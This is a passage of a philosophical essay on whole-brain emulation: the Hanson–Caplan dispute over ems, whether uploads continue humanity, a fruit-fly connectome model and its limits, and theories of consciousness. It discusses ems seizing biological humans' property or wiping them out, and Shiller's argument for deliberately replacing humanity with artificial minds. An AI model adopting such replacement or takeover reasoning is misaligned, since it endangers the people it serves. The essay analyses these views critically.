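His colleague Bryan Caplan, also an economist, published ten criticisms of the book on the website Econlib in June 2016. The most relevant one here is about Hanson's statement that he would leave aside whether an em is conscious or is the same person as its original, and study only the social consequences. Caplan thought Hanson had only pretended to do this, and that the whole book assumed that "Ems are just as human as you or me". His evidence was how little Hanson wrote about biological humans. Caplan thought a neutral author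 would have given them half the book, and he later wrote on Econlib that they got about 2 per cent. Hanson had also told readers who saw no point in imagining the lives of their descendants to stop reading. Caplan takes "my descendants" to mean the biological humans, and believes that almost everyone else does too.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that these complaints were about language and emphasis. He said nobody could read a book that replaced every "people" with a phrase about machines that act like humans. He also said very little happens to biological humans in the em era, so equal treatment would have meant a very short book. Caplan called this bizarre in his rejoinder, *The Age of Em*, on Bet On It. By Hanson's own account, biological humans become fabulously rich almost overnight, and Caplan wanted to know how happy they would be, how many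 children they would have and what would become of their religions. He wrote that ignoring all that makes sense only if the ems are literally conscious.

Caplan seems to be right about the word "descendants". A writer can call ems "people" for convenience, but calling them the reader's descendants takes a side on whether humanity continues in them.

### Three questions and three numbers

On 13 June 2016, in a short Econlib post, Caplan asked Hanson to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). Hanson replied the same day, protesting that he had written as an expert on facts, so his values should have no bearing on the book's quality. He also said that the third question made sense only if Caplan wanted a value for the entire future, and he reinterpreted the first to match.

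| What Caplan asked Hanson to rate | How Hanson read it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Earth as it currently exists | Humans continue without ems or any other AI until they naturally go extinct | 2 |
| The Age of Em as Hanson describes it | Civilisation reaches the em stage and so has a decent chance of continuing further | 5 |
| The Age of Em if it ends in human extinction within one objective year | Biological humans go extinct a year later | 4.9 |

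On these numbers, losing every biological human would be a thirtieth as bad as the arrival of ems would be good. Hanson would also much prefer a future in which ems arrive and all biological humans die within a year to one in which humans live out their natural span without AI.

Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that this was what he had expected and feared. He saw no danger of robots wiping out mankind. But if they did, he would consider it the worst event in history, and no number of ems, even infinitely many, could make up for it. He was sure that Hanson would be horrified to watch robots kill everyone he knew, and couldn't see why Hanson felt no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future.

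Hanson replied in the comments that a drop from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge, which he thinks it is. That shows that he isn't indifferent to the loss, but Caplan's point was that ems could not compensate for it at all. Hanson addressed Caplan's point in another reply, arguing that Caplan's horror makes sense only to people who think that nothing is conscious or matters morally unless it is made of many atoms with exactly eight protons, that is, oxygen atoms. He called this a "bizarrely numerological moral theory".

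The jibe works only if Caplan grants that ems are conscious, and he doesn't. In his summary he asks why mere simulations would be conscious. If ems feel nothing, his verdict follows easily, without any need to ask what humanity is. If they do feel, he needs a further reason why any number of conscious people who remember human lives would do nothing to offset the loss of the species, and he gives none in these posts.

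They also disagreed about how biological humans might come to an end. Hanson hoped that ems would leave them alone for the same reasons that people today don't rob and kill the retired. Robbing and killing them would threaten legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and workers have personal ties to retirees. Caplan answered that ems think so fast that they live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing the humans' property, he estimated, the chance in any one human year would be around 40 per cent.

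That figure implies about a hundred em generations a year, each with the same independent risk of 0.5 per cent, since 0.995 to the hundredth power is roughly 0.6. Over two years, the longest Hanson expects the era to last, the risk would be about 63 per cent. Hanson said that he had offered a reasonable hope and no guarantees. Caplan, who by then was calling the argument a proof that humans would probably be wiped out within a year, pressed him to say what was wrong with it. But the 40 per cent was the chance that humans would lose their property, not that they would be wiped out.

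Caplan did not expect any of this, because he thought employers would copy only docile, robot-like people. In Overcoming Bias' *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson asked how his forecasts would rank for accuracy against those of tenured social scientists given the same task. Caplan put him at the 20th percentile, mainly for missing this point about docility. So on Caplan's view, ems are either too unlike us to be dangerous or human enough to take over. This is a problem for anyone who wants emulations to continue the human line, because the emulations with the best claim to be our descendants are also the ones biological humans have most reason to fear.

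### What Hanson means by a descendant

Hanson later defended his use of the word "descendants". In Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he says he means it literally, as a technical term in the general theory of Darwinian selection. If a thing tends to cause similar things later on, and those have the same tendency, they are its descendants, with or without DNA. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he counts as "genes" whatever codes for behaviour, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. An AI that inherits our love of music, law and liberty would therefore be our descendant. Hanson was writing about AI in general, but an emulation has a much stronger claim to be a descendant, since it inherits nearly everything in one person's mind.

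The definition is very broad, though. Hanson accepts that if you kick a pebble into other pebbles, the moving pebbles are technically your descendants, and so is any novel you write. He says they aren't very valuable descendants, because they share few of your features or can't keep the line going for long. The descendants most worth indulging inherit a lot from you, need your support, do little harm to your other descendants and are likely to spread. By that standard, emulations that wiped out the biological humans would be poor descendants, even if they inherited a lot.

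A reader commented beneath the post that extending a word to new cases doesn't show that anyone should extend their affections too. Hanson answers in Quillette that natural selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants, even very different ones. But this is a claim about which instincts spread, so it gives no reason to extend her affections to a person who loves her grandchildren and doesn't care whether her instincts spread.

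The same people might also judge the matter differently before and after being uploaded. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that only half of those who imagine stepping into a *Star Trek* transporter think that the person who steps out is them, whereas nearly everyone who imagines stepping out thinks that they were the person who stepped in. He concludes that biological humans probably won't see ems as basically the same as themselves. The ten billion of 2150 would presumably have few doubts that humanity had survived, whether or not it had.

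### Emulations compared with children

A child and an emulation both exist because particular human beings existed, and both can produce others like themselves. But a child has two parents, so human family lines keep joining, whereas an emulation comes from a single brain. Scanning ten billion people once each would start ten billion lines that never met. Moravec expected minds to overcome this by merging some of their memories, which he compared to the way sex shuffles genes. In the long run, he thought, each of us would remember mostly other people's experiences.

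Emulations continue humanity best in their memories and values. Parents spend twenty years trying to pass on a language, some skills and a sense of right and wrong, often with disappointing results, while an emulation has all of these from the first day. Finneron-Burns discusses a case from the philosopher Johann Frick that suggests this inheritance matters. Frick imagines human generations that each start from scratch, with no idea that earlier ones existed. He says the species survives there, but much of what we mean by humanity is lost. If he is right, a lineage must inherit some knowledge to preserve humanity in this fuller sense, and emulations inherit more than any children ever have.

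The comparison fails on genes, because emulations have none. In ordinary descent the common human stock of genes carries on, even though, as a defender might point out, any one ancestor's share falls below a thousandth after ten generations. In 2150 that stock has died out, though perhaps not for good. Peter Gerdes, a reader who joined the discussion on Econlib, doubted that people could go extinct once ems exist, since making synthetic egg and sperm cells and assembling a human genome looks much easier than scanning a brain. If so, the emulations could bring the species back whenever they liked.

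A child is also somebody new. If Dave died in the scan, his emulation is numerically a new individual too, but its character and past are copied from his. A whole generation of such emulations would include no one with a new personality. Unlike births, copying adults doesn't bring in people who have yet to form any opinions. Unless the emulations found a way to raise new minds from infancy, the population in 2150 and ever after would consist of people who remember growing up before the scans, which would make them more like a last generation that had stopped ageing than a next generation.

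The remaining difference is that parents usually survive having children, while a destructive scan kills the person it copies. How bad this is depends on timing, as it did for Dave. If people waited until the last day of their lives to be scanned, the change would look much like ordinary succession between generations, but if everyone were scanned at forty, it would be the largest loss of life in history. If the scans were non-destructive, no one would die from them.

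Some of these histories are much worse than others, but who descends from whom is the same in all of them. A son who murders his father is still his son, so if ems are our descendants, they would remain so even if they did what Caplan fears.

### Whether humanity needs human bodies

Emulations lack genes and a life that starts from nothing, and most of what separates them from children comes down to the body in this way. Finneron-Burns thinks the lack of a human body is decisive.

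She reaches her definition by elimination, using three cases in which the species seems to outlive humanity. In the first, her virus destroys reason. In the second, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but never rebuild the population. In the third, everyone's life is wretched. She concludes that reason, culture and flourishing belong in the definition. But if it included nothing else, uploads or advanced AI could be humanity without a single human being, as Bostrom and Ord accept. She grants that such beings could flourish, and might well live longer than we do and feel no physical pain. In that case, she says, perhaps we should worry less about delaying human extinction and more about preparing our successors before it comes.

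She suspects many people will recoil from this and insist on human bodies. But adding bodies to the definition doesn't help, because someone can still ask why they belong there.

Her own explanation comes from Bernard Williams, who argues in *The Human Prejudice* (2006) that the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important. People who feel insignificant among the galaxies think human life has failed some test, but there is no such test. Things can still be important to someone, and human beings are important to us. When we hear that there are human beings in a burning building, we send help without first asking how rational or self-aware they are.

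Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer call this speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replies that racists, when challenged, had to bring in further claims, such as false ones about intelligence, while "It's a human being" already works as a reason on its own.

Williams tests the idea with a story about benevolent aliens who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. For the sake of stability, they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate, and others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams says the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea that we already use all the time. He warns that people who reject it might have to agree if the aliens concluded that the universe would be better off without us.

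Finneron-Burns contrasts what matters to us with what matters from the point of view of the cosmos. Williams denied that there is any such point of view, and his position suits her better than her own. If the cosmos has no point of view, nobody can tell us that the machines would be better from it.

The appeal to loyalty has a weakness when applied to emulations, because loyalty to a group doesn't settle who belongs to it. Nobody in Williams's story doubts that the aliens are outsiders, but the emulations of 2150 would carry the "Defend humanity" banner themselves, and Dave's wife might carry it beside them. Williams does speak of the species, and he notes that we and the aliens could never merge by having children together, as rival human groups do. The same is true of emulations, so one of his followers could draw the line at bodies without being arbitrary. But that line would depend on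 people's actual loyalties, and if Hanson is right about the transporter, people would be loyal to those on both sides of it.

Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that making such successors could give our own lives more meaning, partly by creating a "collective afterlife" of human-like lives that continue after we die.

Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who objects that the contrast between humanism and racism is accidental. Racists could drop their bad reasons and simply prefer their own race, just as humanists prefer their own species. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, and that an accidental fact about us can still be a deep one. This explains why so many people care about human bodies, but it gives those who don't care no reason to, and Williams would not have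 expected it to.

### Replacement on purpose

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that we should bring about our own replacement. Shiller assumes that engineers will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait they choose, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love, and that they could fairly easily leave out human cruelty, unreasonable desires and the miseries of ageing.

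Shiller's argument begins with something most people accept, that it would be wrong to wreck the climate for our own benefit. Doing so would also change which people are born, so the future people who suffered from it would not otherwise have existed, and none of them could say it had left them worse off. The wrong must then lie in choosing a worse future over a better one. But if that is wrong, Shiller sees no good excuse for passing up a much better future that would require comparatively little sacrifice from us. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would do more good supporting artificial lives than human ones. So once such creatures are possible, he concludes, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race".

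He rules out force and suicide. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls this the good and decent thing to do, but he doesn't claim it is a duty, and he would not bar anyone from having babies.

Shiller answers those who would rather improve human beings that it is probably easier to design a good life from scratch than to repair bodies that did not evolve to be easy to fix. Others value human beings for the variety they add, and he answers that designed creatures could vary far more, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities. Humans would then not be extinct, so this concession departs from his thesis as stated but changes little of its substance.

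Shiller's case supports emulations less than it might seem to. Emulations of people alive now would keep much of the cruelty and frustrated desire that he wants to leave behind, and by his reasoning the ten billion of 2150 should in turn make way for minds that somebody designed. Like Finneron-Burns, he calls the outcome extinction, but he thinks it would be an improvement. He compares our attachment to our own species to people's biases in favour of their own sex or race, a comparison Williams rejects. Shiller allows that a reader could take his argument as a reason to give up one of its assumptions, and the most likely candidate is the assumption that nothing of value in us is irreplaceable.

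Finneron-Burns is at the other extreme. On her account, it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to die out and leave nothing. That doesn't follow from her definition alone. Even if emulations aren't humanity, a world full of flourishing emulations might still be far better than an empty one. Loyalty to one's species doesn't rule this out either, since Williams thought it left plenty of room for concern about other animals.

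### Four combinations

Whether the people who undergo uploading survive and whether the human lineage survives are separate matters, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | The lineage continues | The lineage ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Individuals survive** | Everyone is gradually replaced and lives on, as Chalmers expects, and the emulations raise new minds that count as human | Everyone is gradually replaced, body as well as brain, and lives on, but Finneron-Burns is right that humanity needs human bodies |
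| **Individuals die** | Scans kill everyone, but Hanson is right that emulations are our descendants | Scans kill everyone, and Finneron-Burns is right |

Throughout ordinary history, individuals have died while the lineage continued. Someone who accepts both Olson's view of scanning and Hanson's view of descent can refuse a scan out of self-preservation and still think humanity will continue if everyone else accepts one.

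The case in which individuals survive and the lineage ends is much stranger. If surgeons replaced the last biological part of the last person who still had one, no one would die and everyone would go home to the same family, but humanity would be extinct on Finneron-Burns's definition. She could accept this, since a country can also dissolve without any of its citizens dying. But people dread extinction in large part because everyone dies, and it is hard to see why they should dread this kind.

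## The emulated fruit fly: how accurate an emulation must be

So far, Dave's emulation and Hanson's ems have been accurate by assumption. A real emulation would have faults, and with enough of them it would be neither Dave nor anyone's descendant. No one has emulated a human brain, but there is a working model of a fruit fly's brain, and its makers have published its mistakes as well as its successes. In March 2026 a company in San Francisco gave that model a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded an animal.

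### A brain built from a wiring map

The model is built from the connectome of one female fruit fly, whose brain has roughly 140,000 neurons. Software traced the neurons, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting the tracing. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 of those neurons and some 50 million synapses. That is about 91 per cent of the neurons, just over the 90 per cent that Zanichelli and colleagues require to call a model "whole brain".

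Every neuron in the program follows the same simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. A neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down, and between signals it leaks back towards rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, which sends a signal to every neuron downstream, and its voltage resets. With v for the voltage, g for the input and time in milliseconds, the rule is:

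dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20

dg/dt = −g / 5

The input g fades within a few milliseconds, and the voltage responds to it slowly. Each time an upstream neuron fires, g jumps by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse it has onto the receiving neuron. If it has 100 excitatory synapses, g jumps by 27.5 millivolts, but much of that fades before the voltage can respond, and the voltage peaks only about 4 millivolts above rest. The receiving neuron fires at 7 millivolts above rest, so one such signal isn't enough to make it fire, but two arriving together are.

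A connectome made with an electron microscope does not directly show whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours. Software predicts from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and the model treats acetylcholine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory.

The 0.275 is the only number the researchers tuned. They chose it so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts the fly's feeding tube, at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They took the other settings from earlier work on flies and used the same values for every neuron.

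### What the model gets right and wrong

To run an experiment, the researchers stimulate some sensory neurons in the program and see which other neurons fire. When they stimulated the sugar sensors, MN9 fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in one run out of a hundred, so the result depends on this fly's actual wiring. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight triggered MN9.

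The model also made new predictions. One group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, responds to weak salt, and researchers had thought it attracted flies to food. In the model it suppressed feeding. Shiu and colleagues then bred flies whose Ir94e neurons they could switch on with light. When they did so, the flies stopped extending their feeding tubes towards weak sugar. As the model had also predicted, a strong sugar solution overcame this effect, though it did not when the researchers switched on the bitter-sensing neurons instead.

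The researchers then modeled how flies groom their antennae. One set of touch neurons has 78 synapses directly onto a neuron that triggers grooming, yet in the model it barely excited that neuron. Imaging in living flies confirmed this weak response.

The model got 91 per cent of the 164 predictions that the team could test right. That figure is a little flattering, because 106 of the predictions came from a screen in which the researchers activated one cell type at a time and watched whether the feeding tube moved. For 92 types it didn't, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. The model scored 95 per cent, but it missed four of the fourteen types that do move the tube. Without the screen, its accuracy is 84 per cent. The predictions covered only feeding and grooming, a small part of what a fly does.

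The mistakes seem to come from features of the brain that the model leaves out. A neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies, apparently by inhibiting another neuron that inhibits the feeding circuit. In the model, every neuron is silent until stimulated, so there is no inhibition for Phantom to lift. Another neuron, Usnea, seems to work through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act well beyond a single synapse, which the model doesn't include. It also omits hunger and other internal states, direct electrical contacts between neurons, and the shapes of the neurons.

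The model's largest omission is learning. Real fruit flies remember which smells came with a shock, and males that a female has rejected court less eagerly afterwards. In the model no synapse ever changes, so it can't form lasting memories. It includes what the scanned fly learned during her life only if that learning changed the number of her synapses, because the model leaves out every other difference in their strength.

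### The fly with a body

In Eon Systems' video, a virtual fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust from its antennae, then walks on and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how this works. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world stimulate the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The program then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and converts it into instructions such as "turn left" or "groom". Separate controllers turn the instructions into leg movements.

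For walking, the company slightly modified controllers from NeuroMechFly, other researchers' virtual fly body. Those controllers had learned to imitate real flies, so the connectome contributes little to the graceful walk. The engineers used only a few of a fly's more than a thousand descending neurons and chose by hand how strongly each would affect the body. They also connected a model of the fly's visual system, but it hardly influences behaviour yet, and the company calls it somewhat "decorative". The decisions to feed and groom do come from the brain model, which could already produce them without a body.

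Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, made a stronger claim in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). Hanson and Anders Sandberg are among the company's advisers. Andregg called the result "a real uploaded animal" with 91 per cent behaviour accuracy, though he also said that it couldn't form long-term memories. The 91 per cent matches the bodiless model's score, which mostly measured whether the right neurons fired. The technical post gives no separate score for the embodied fly and warns against reading the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

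Two weeks after the announcement, researchers released what they called a digital sphinx. As The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports, they had used a network based on a nematode worm's connectome to drive the body of a virtual fruit fly. This was clearly not an uploaded fly. With enough training, a network based on the wrong brain can produce the right movements, so a lifelike video is weak evidence that an emulated fly brain is controlling the body.

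A better map has since removed one of the obstacles. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) maps a male's brain together with his nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. Modellers can now trace a command from the brain through the cord, where Eon had to guess.

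Within days, hobbyists had virtual flies playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked at the code he could find and reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of the projects did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned a single song and could not play others.

### Eleven levels of detail and nine criteria of success

Even Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation, objected to the claim that a fly had been uploaded and asked the field to agree on what counts as success. Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed an answer in 2008 that separates how finely a model represents the brain from how much of the original it reproduces.

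*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* lists eleven levels of detail for an emulation. A level 1 model represents the brain's functions in broad blocks, without neurons. Level 4 is a network of neurons that fire, level 5 adds ion channels and the currents through them, and level 6 adds the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules. Level 7 adds proteins and gene activity, and level 11 includes quantum interactions. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most experts thought emulating a human would take a level between 4 and 6. Two thought it might take level 8 or 9, at least at first. The fly model is a simple version of level 4, since its synapses never change.

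The criteria of success run from an inventory of parts to the survival of a person.

| Criterion | What it requires | The fly model |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components and how they interact | Partial: it lacks most of the chemistry |
| 1b. Complete scan | A detailed scan of the whole brain | Done |
| 2. Brain database | The scan matched to the parts | Partial |
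| 3. Functional emulation | A substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as sleeping or waking states | Not reached: it is silent until stimulated |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The species' full range of behaviour and learning | Not reached: it cannot learn |
| 5. Individual emulation | Activity more like one particular brain's than any other's, with most of its memories and skills | Not shown |
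| 6a. Social role | Ability to fill a role in society; at the limit, friends cannot tell it from the original | Does not apply |
| 6b. Mind | Experience of the same kind as the original's | Unknown |
| 6c. Personal identity | The original could rationally care about it as their own future | Unknown |

So the fly model falls between the second criterion and the third. That is remarkable for a program with one tuned number, but it is a long way from an uploaded animal. Andregg might reply that "uploaded" should mean only that someone has copied an animal's wiring and run the copy, but a human upload could meet that definition and have no memory of the previous day.

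The fifth criterion makes sense even for flies. Genetically identical flies differ in habits that last for days, such as a preference for turning left or right, and an emulation of a particular fly would share her habit. To check, researchers would need to know how she behaved before they sliced her brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues point out that datasets combining the activity and the wiring of the same animal are exceptionally rare. In any case, the embodied fly is a composite of one fly's brain, a body scanned from another and a visual system assembled from further data.

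Which of the table's criteria the ten billion emulations of 2150 must meet depends on what one means by humanity. If it means human capacities, they must meet the fourth criterion and probably 6b. If it means descendants in Hanson's sense, they must inherit a good deal from somebody, which comes close to requiring the fifth. Only Dave, who is wondering whether to sign the consent form, needs 6c.

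### The distance to a mouse and a person

All the figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues except the human computing requirement, which is their mouse estimate scaled up by the number of neurons.

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the brain | about 140,000 | about 70 million | about 86 billion |
| Brain volume in cubic millimetres | 0.04 | 420–460 | about 1.2 million |
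| Largest piece mapped to the synapse | the whole brain | about 1 cubic millimetre | about 1 cubic millimetre |
| Image data for a whole brain | 80 terabytes | 1 million terabytes | 2–2.8 billion terabytes |
| Most neurons recorded at once | tens of thousands | about 1 million | about 100 with one probe |
| Computing needed to run simple neurons | one graphics chip | 0.1 petaflops, 1–2 terabytes of memory | roughly 25–350 petaflops, 1,300–2,600 terabytes of memory |

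Computing speed is the smallest of these problems, because large data centres already exceed the petaflops needed to emulate a human brain (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). Memory is a tighter constraint. The largest chips available when the report came out held 288 gigabytes, so a human emulation would need between 4,500 and 9,000 of them, and they would have to exchange signals very fast.

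Scanning is harder. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing a mouse's neurons would cost $7 billion and one person's $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than those of larval zebrafish. Even if the price fell a millionfold, reconstructing one person's neurons would cost $8.6 million, far too much to upload ten billion people.

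More money may not solve the problem of recording neurons. Light scatters too much in a mouse's brain for researchers to observe activity in the deeper cells, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record all of a mouse's neurons at once. Modellers would instead have to infer each neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The plan is to learn the method on worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure neurons' behaviour as well as their structure and chemistry.

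Flies may also be misleadingly easy to emulate. Mineault notes that fly brains are very alike from one animal to the next, and that their wiring provides much of what a mammal's cortex acquires through learning. A model that counts synapses and ignores learning can therefore work fairly well for a fly. A person's wiring reflects decades of experience, and a model with the same omissions would lose most of what makes the person an individual.

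### The errors that would matter in a person

The fly model fails where chemistry matters and where the brain is already active before any stimulus arrives. If a human emulation had milder versions of these faults, its mistakes would be concentrated in certain parts of the mind, and it could be excellent at some things and consistently wrong about others.

Lost memories are the error people usually worry about first, and they may be the easiest to find, because the emulation could check its memories against photographs, diaries and what friends remember. The harm depends on which memories are missing. Losing one in a hundred at random would be like ordinary forgetting, but if the missing memories were all about a man's daughter, she would have reason to say the emulation was not her father.

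Character is harder to check because it isn't located in one part of the brain, and a slight error in a widely shared parameter could change it. The fly model uses a single number for the strength of every synapse, and raising that number makes the whole brain more excitable. In an emulated person, a similar error might cause a shorter temper or more worry, which people could easily mistake for a reaction to the stress of being uploaded.

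The fly emulation's omissions look most serious for emotion. Studies have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them neuropeptides, and researchers can watch only a few of those at work in a living animal. Hormones are also difficult to emulate because many come from the body. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that engineers need to model only the brain and some parts of the body. They may well be right, but research on flies gives reason for caution. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a 2026 map in which local circuits throughout the nervous system control much of the fly's behaviour. If engineers gave every upload a standard simulated body with standard hormones, the uploads might lose individual differences that came from their own glands.

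### An emulation that remembers almost everything and grieves differently

Suppose Dave's emulation has 99 per cent of his memories. Some years before the scan, Dave's father died, and Dave barely slept for months and rang his sister every night. After the scan, his wife dies. The emulation remembers how Dave grieved for his father and remembers thirty years of marriage, but it arranges the funeral competently and is back at work on Monday. It truthfully tells Dave's sister that it expected to feel worse by now.

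The emulation easily passes the fifth criterion, which requires only that it be more like Dave than like anyone else, because nobody else has Dave's memories. It would also have fooled his friends until the week of the funeral. Comparing Dave's emulation with other people doesn't distinguish a good copy from a rather poor one.

Sandberg and Bostrom rightly require only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done, which is a looser test than whether Dave himself would have reacted like this. Brains are noisy, and people sometimes grieve lightly for someone they loved, so even Dave might have surprised his family. One funeral therefore can't show that the emulation is faulty, and the real Dave isn't available for comparison.

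A stroke can do something similar to a living man. He may keep his memories but lose much of his feeling for other people, and his family may say that he isn't the man they knew. The psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols surveyed relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases, and found that changes in moral character contributed far more than memory loss to the feeling that the patient had become someone else. Even so, no one holds a funeral for the stroke patient or lets his children inherit. His relatives are describing his character, and they still visit the same individual in hospital.

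We can treat the stroke patient as a survivor without saying the same of the emulation, even though its fault is no worse, because the patient still has the same living brain, though damaged. On Weber's view or Olson's, that is enough to make him the same person however much he has changed. The emulation's only claim to be Dave is that it resembles him and got the resemblance from his brain. Anyone who thinks such a claim can succeed should give a loss of resemblance more weight in the emulation than in the patient. Weber and Olson would say that the emulation was never Dave, so its grief makes no difference.

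Parfit's standard is easier to meet. He thought psychological continuity needs only about half of the direct links, such as memories and intentions, that normally connect a person from one day to the next. The emulation has many more than half. On his view, Dave has most of what matters in survival, except whatever part of it lay in how he loved people.

Twenty years of ordinary life would change Dave more. He would forget far more than one per cent of what he knew at forty, and might take a death quite differently at sixty. We don't usually mind this, partly because the change would have a history he could recognise as his own, such as nursing a parent or losing his faith. The emulation's coolness has no such history, because it comes from a setting that somebody got wrong. That makes it more like the stroke, except that engineers who found the mistake might be able to correct it.

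The comparison with strokes fails when everyone has the same fault. A stroke changes one person and leaves his family and neighbours with the same capacity to feel as before. If the emulation software models some neuropeptide badly, it changes all ten billion people at once, and no unaffected relative would be left to notice. Each person might still fall within the normal human range, as Dave's emulation does, while humanity as a whole had lost most of its capacity for grief. Someone who counts that capacity as part of what should survive could accept every emulation as a tolerable copy of one person and still not accept the population as a tolerable copy of humanity.

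This kind of error is easier to detect than Dave's. Researchers could follow the first few thousand emulations through bereavements and compare them with biological people of the same age. Several thousand calm widowers would be evidence of a fault, though a single one would not. The comparison needs a large biological population, so it would have to happen before most people had uploaded.

### Whether perfect behaviour is enough

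Now suppose the engineers fix every fault, and the emulation weeps when Dave would have wept. It might still feel nothing.

Functionalists think that it would feel what Dave felt because an emulation copies how the parts inside produce the behaviour, which the digital sphinx gets wrong. The right behaviour isn't enough for them. A vast table that listed a suitable reply to every possible remark could hold a perfect conversation, but few functionalists would call it conscious. They can't say, however, how fine the copy must be. If feelings depend on the details of a neuron's chemistry, a level 4 model might reproduce the tears by cruder means without producing the feeling.

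The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks it more likely that only living things can be conscious than that the right computation is sufficient, though he does not claim to have proved it. He holds that brains evolved mainly to keep bodies alive, by predicting and regulating things like heart rate and blood chemistry, and that emotions and the sense of self are fundamentally the experience of this regulation. The process extends down to single cells, which must constantly rebuild themselves or die. A program does not need to regulate itself in this way to keep running. When its simulated blood sugar drops, a number changes and the computer carries on as before.

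A familiar way to put the point is that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Functionalists answer that a simulated calculator does add. Both are true, but neither settles whether experience is more like rain or arithmetic. Seth's argument is strongest for feelings such as hunger and fear, which are plainly about the body. It is less obvious why it would apply to the experience of following a proof.

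The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that a physical system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. The measure of this, phi, depends on the hardware, not the program. In an ordinary computer, each transistor directly affects only a few others, and the chip's layout is the same whether it runs an emulated mind or a spreadsheet. The chip's phi is tiny, so the theory implies that even a flawless emulation running on it would have essentially no experience.

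On Tononi's theory, other kinds of hardware could be conscious. If engineers built a physical unit for every neuron and connected the units as the brain connects its cells, phi could be as high as in the original. The theory therefore distinguishes two kinds of uploading that Chalmers treats as one. A man whose neurons surgeons replace with silicon parts that interact in the same way might stay conscious throughout, while an emulation of him in a data centre would not be conscious. Critics object that the theory also implies that large, simple grids of logic gates are highly conscious, though they do nothing interesting. Tononi accepts this, and many others take it as a reason to reject the theory.

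Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence that different materials can support the same mental states. Shores (2011) likewise hopes that the project's success or failure will supply data for philosophical debates about the mind. It surely would for behaviour and memory, but success would be much weaker evidence about experience. An accurate emulation copies whatever makes people say that they are conscious, so it would say so too, and sound sincere, whichever theory of consciousness was true. Failure would be more informative. If emulations with the right wiring and chemistry were confused about their own feelings, functionalists would have to explain why.

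The fly shows how little evidence there is for judging whether an emulation is conscious. Andregg says that nobody knows what the fly experiences, and that the company is working to give it a rich environment in case it experiences anything. Mineault says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Even a functionalist could agree with Mineault because the model is so crude, but could not give that reason for denying that an accurate emulation in 2150 was conscious.

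People who had to decide without knowing which theory was right could reduce the risk that emulations would not be conscious by running them on hardware with a physical unit for every neuron. This would satisfy Tononi and, if the copy were accurate, the functionalists. The hardware would be more expensive than ordinary chips and would probably make emulations harder to copy and speed up. Seth's objection would remain, since such a machine still would not be alive, and anyone who found it convincing would want some humans to remain biological.

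## The digital twin of the mouse visual cortex: brain models that are not emulations of anyone

The fruit fly model has many faults, but it copies one fly's wiring. Researchers can also model a brain without copying any of it, by recording how its neurons respond to things and training an AI to predict the recordings. The result is a kind of brain-derived AI, though people often call it a "digital twin", which makes it sound like an emulation. If the ten billion minds of 2150 were programs like this, none of them would be Dave or anybody else, however human they seemed.

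### Fourteen mice watching films

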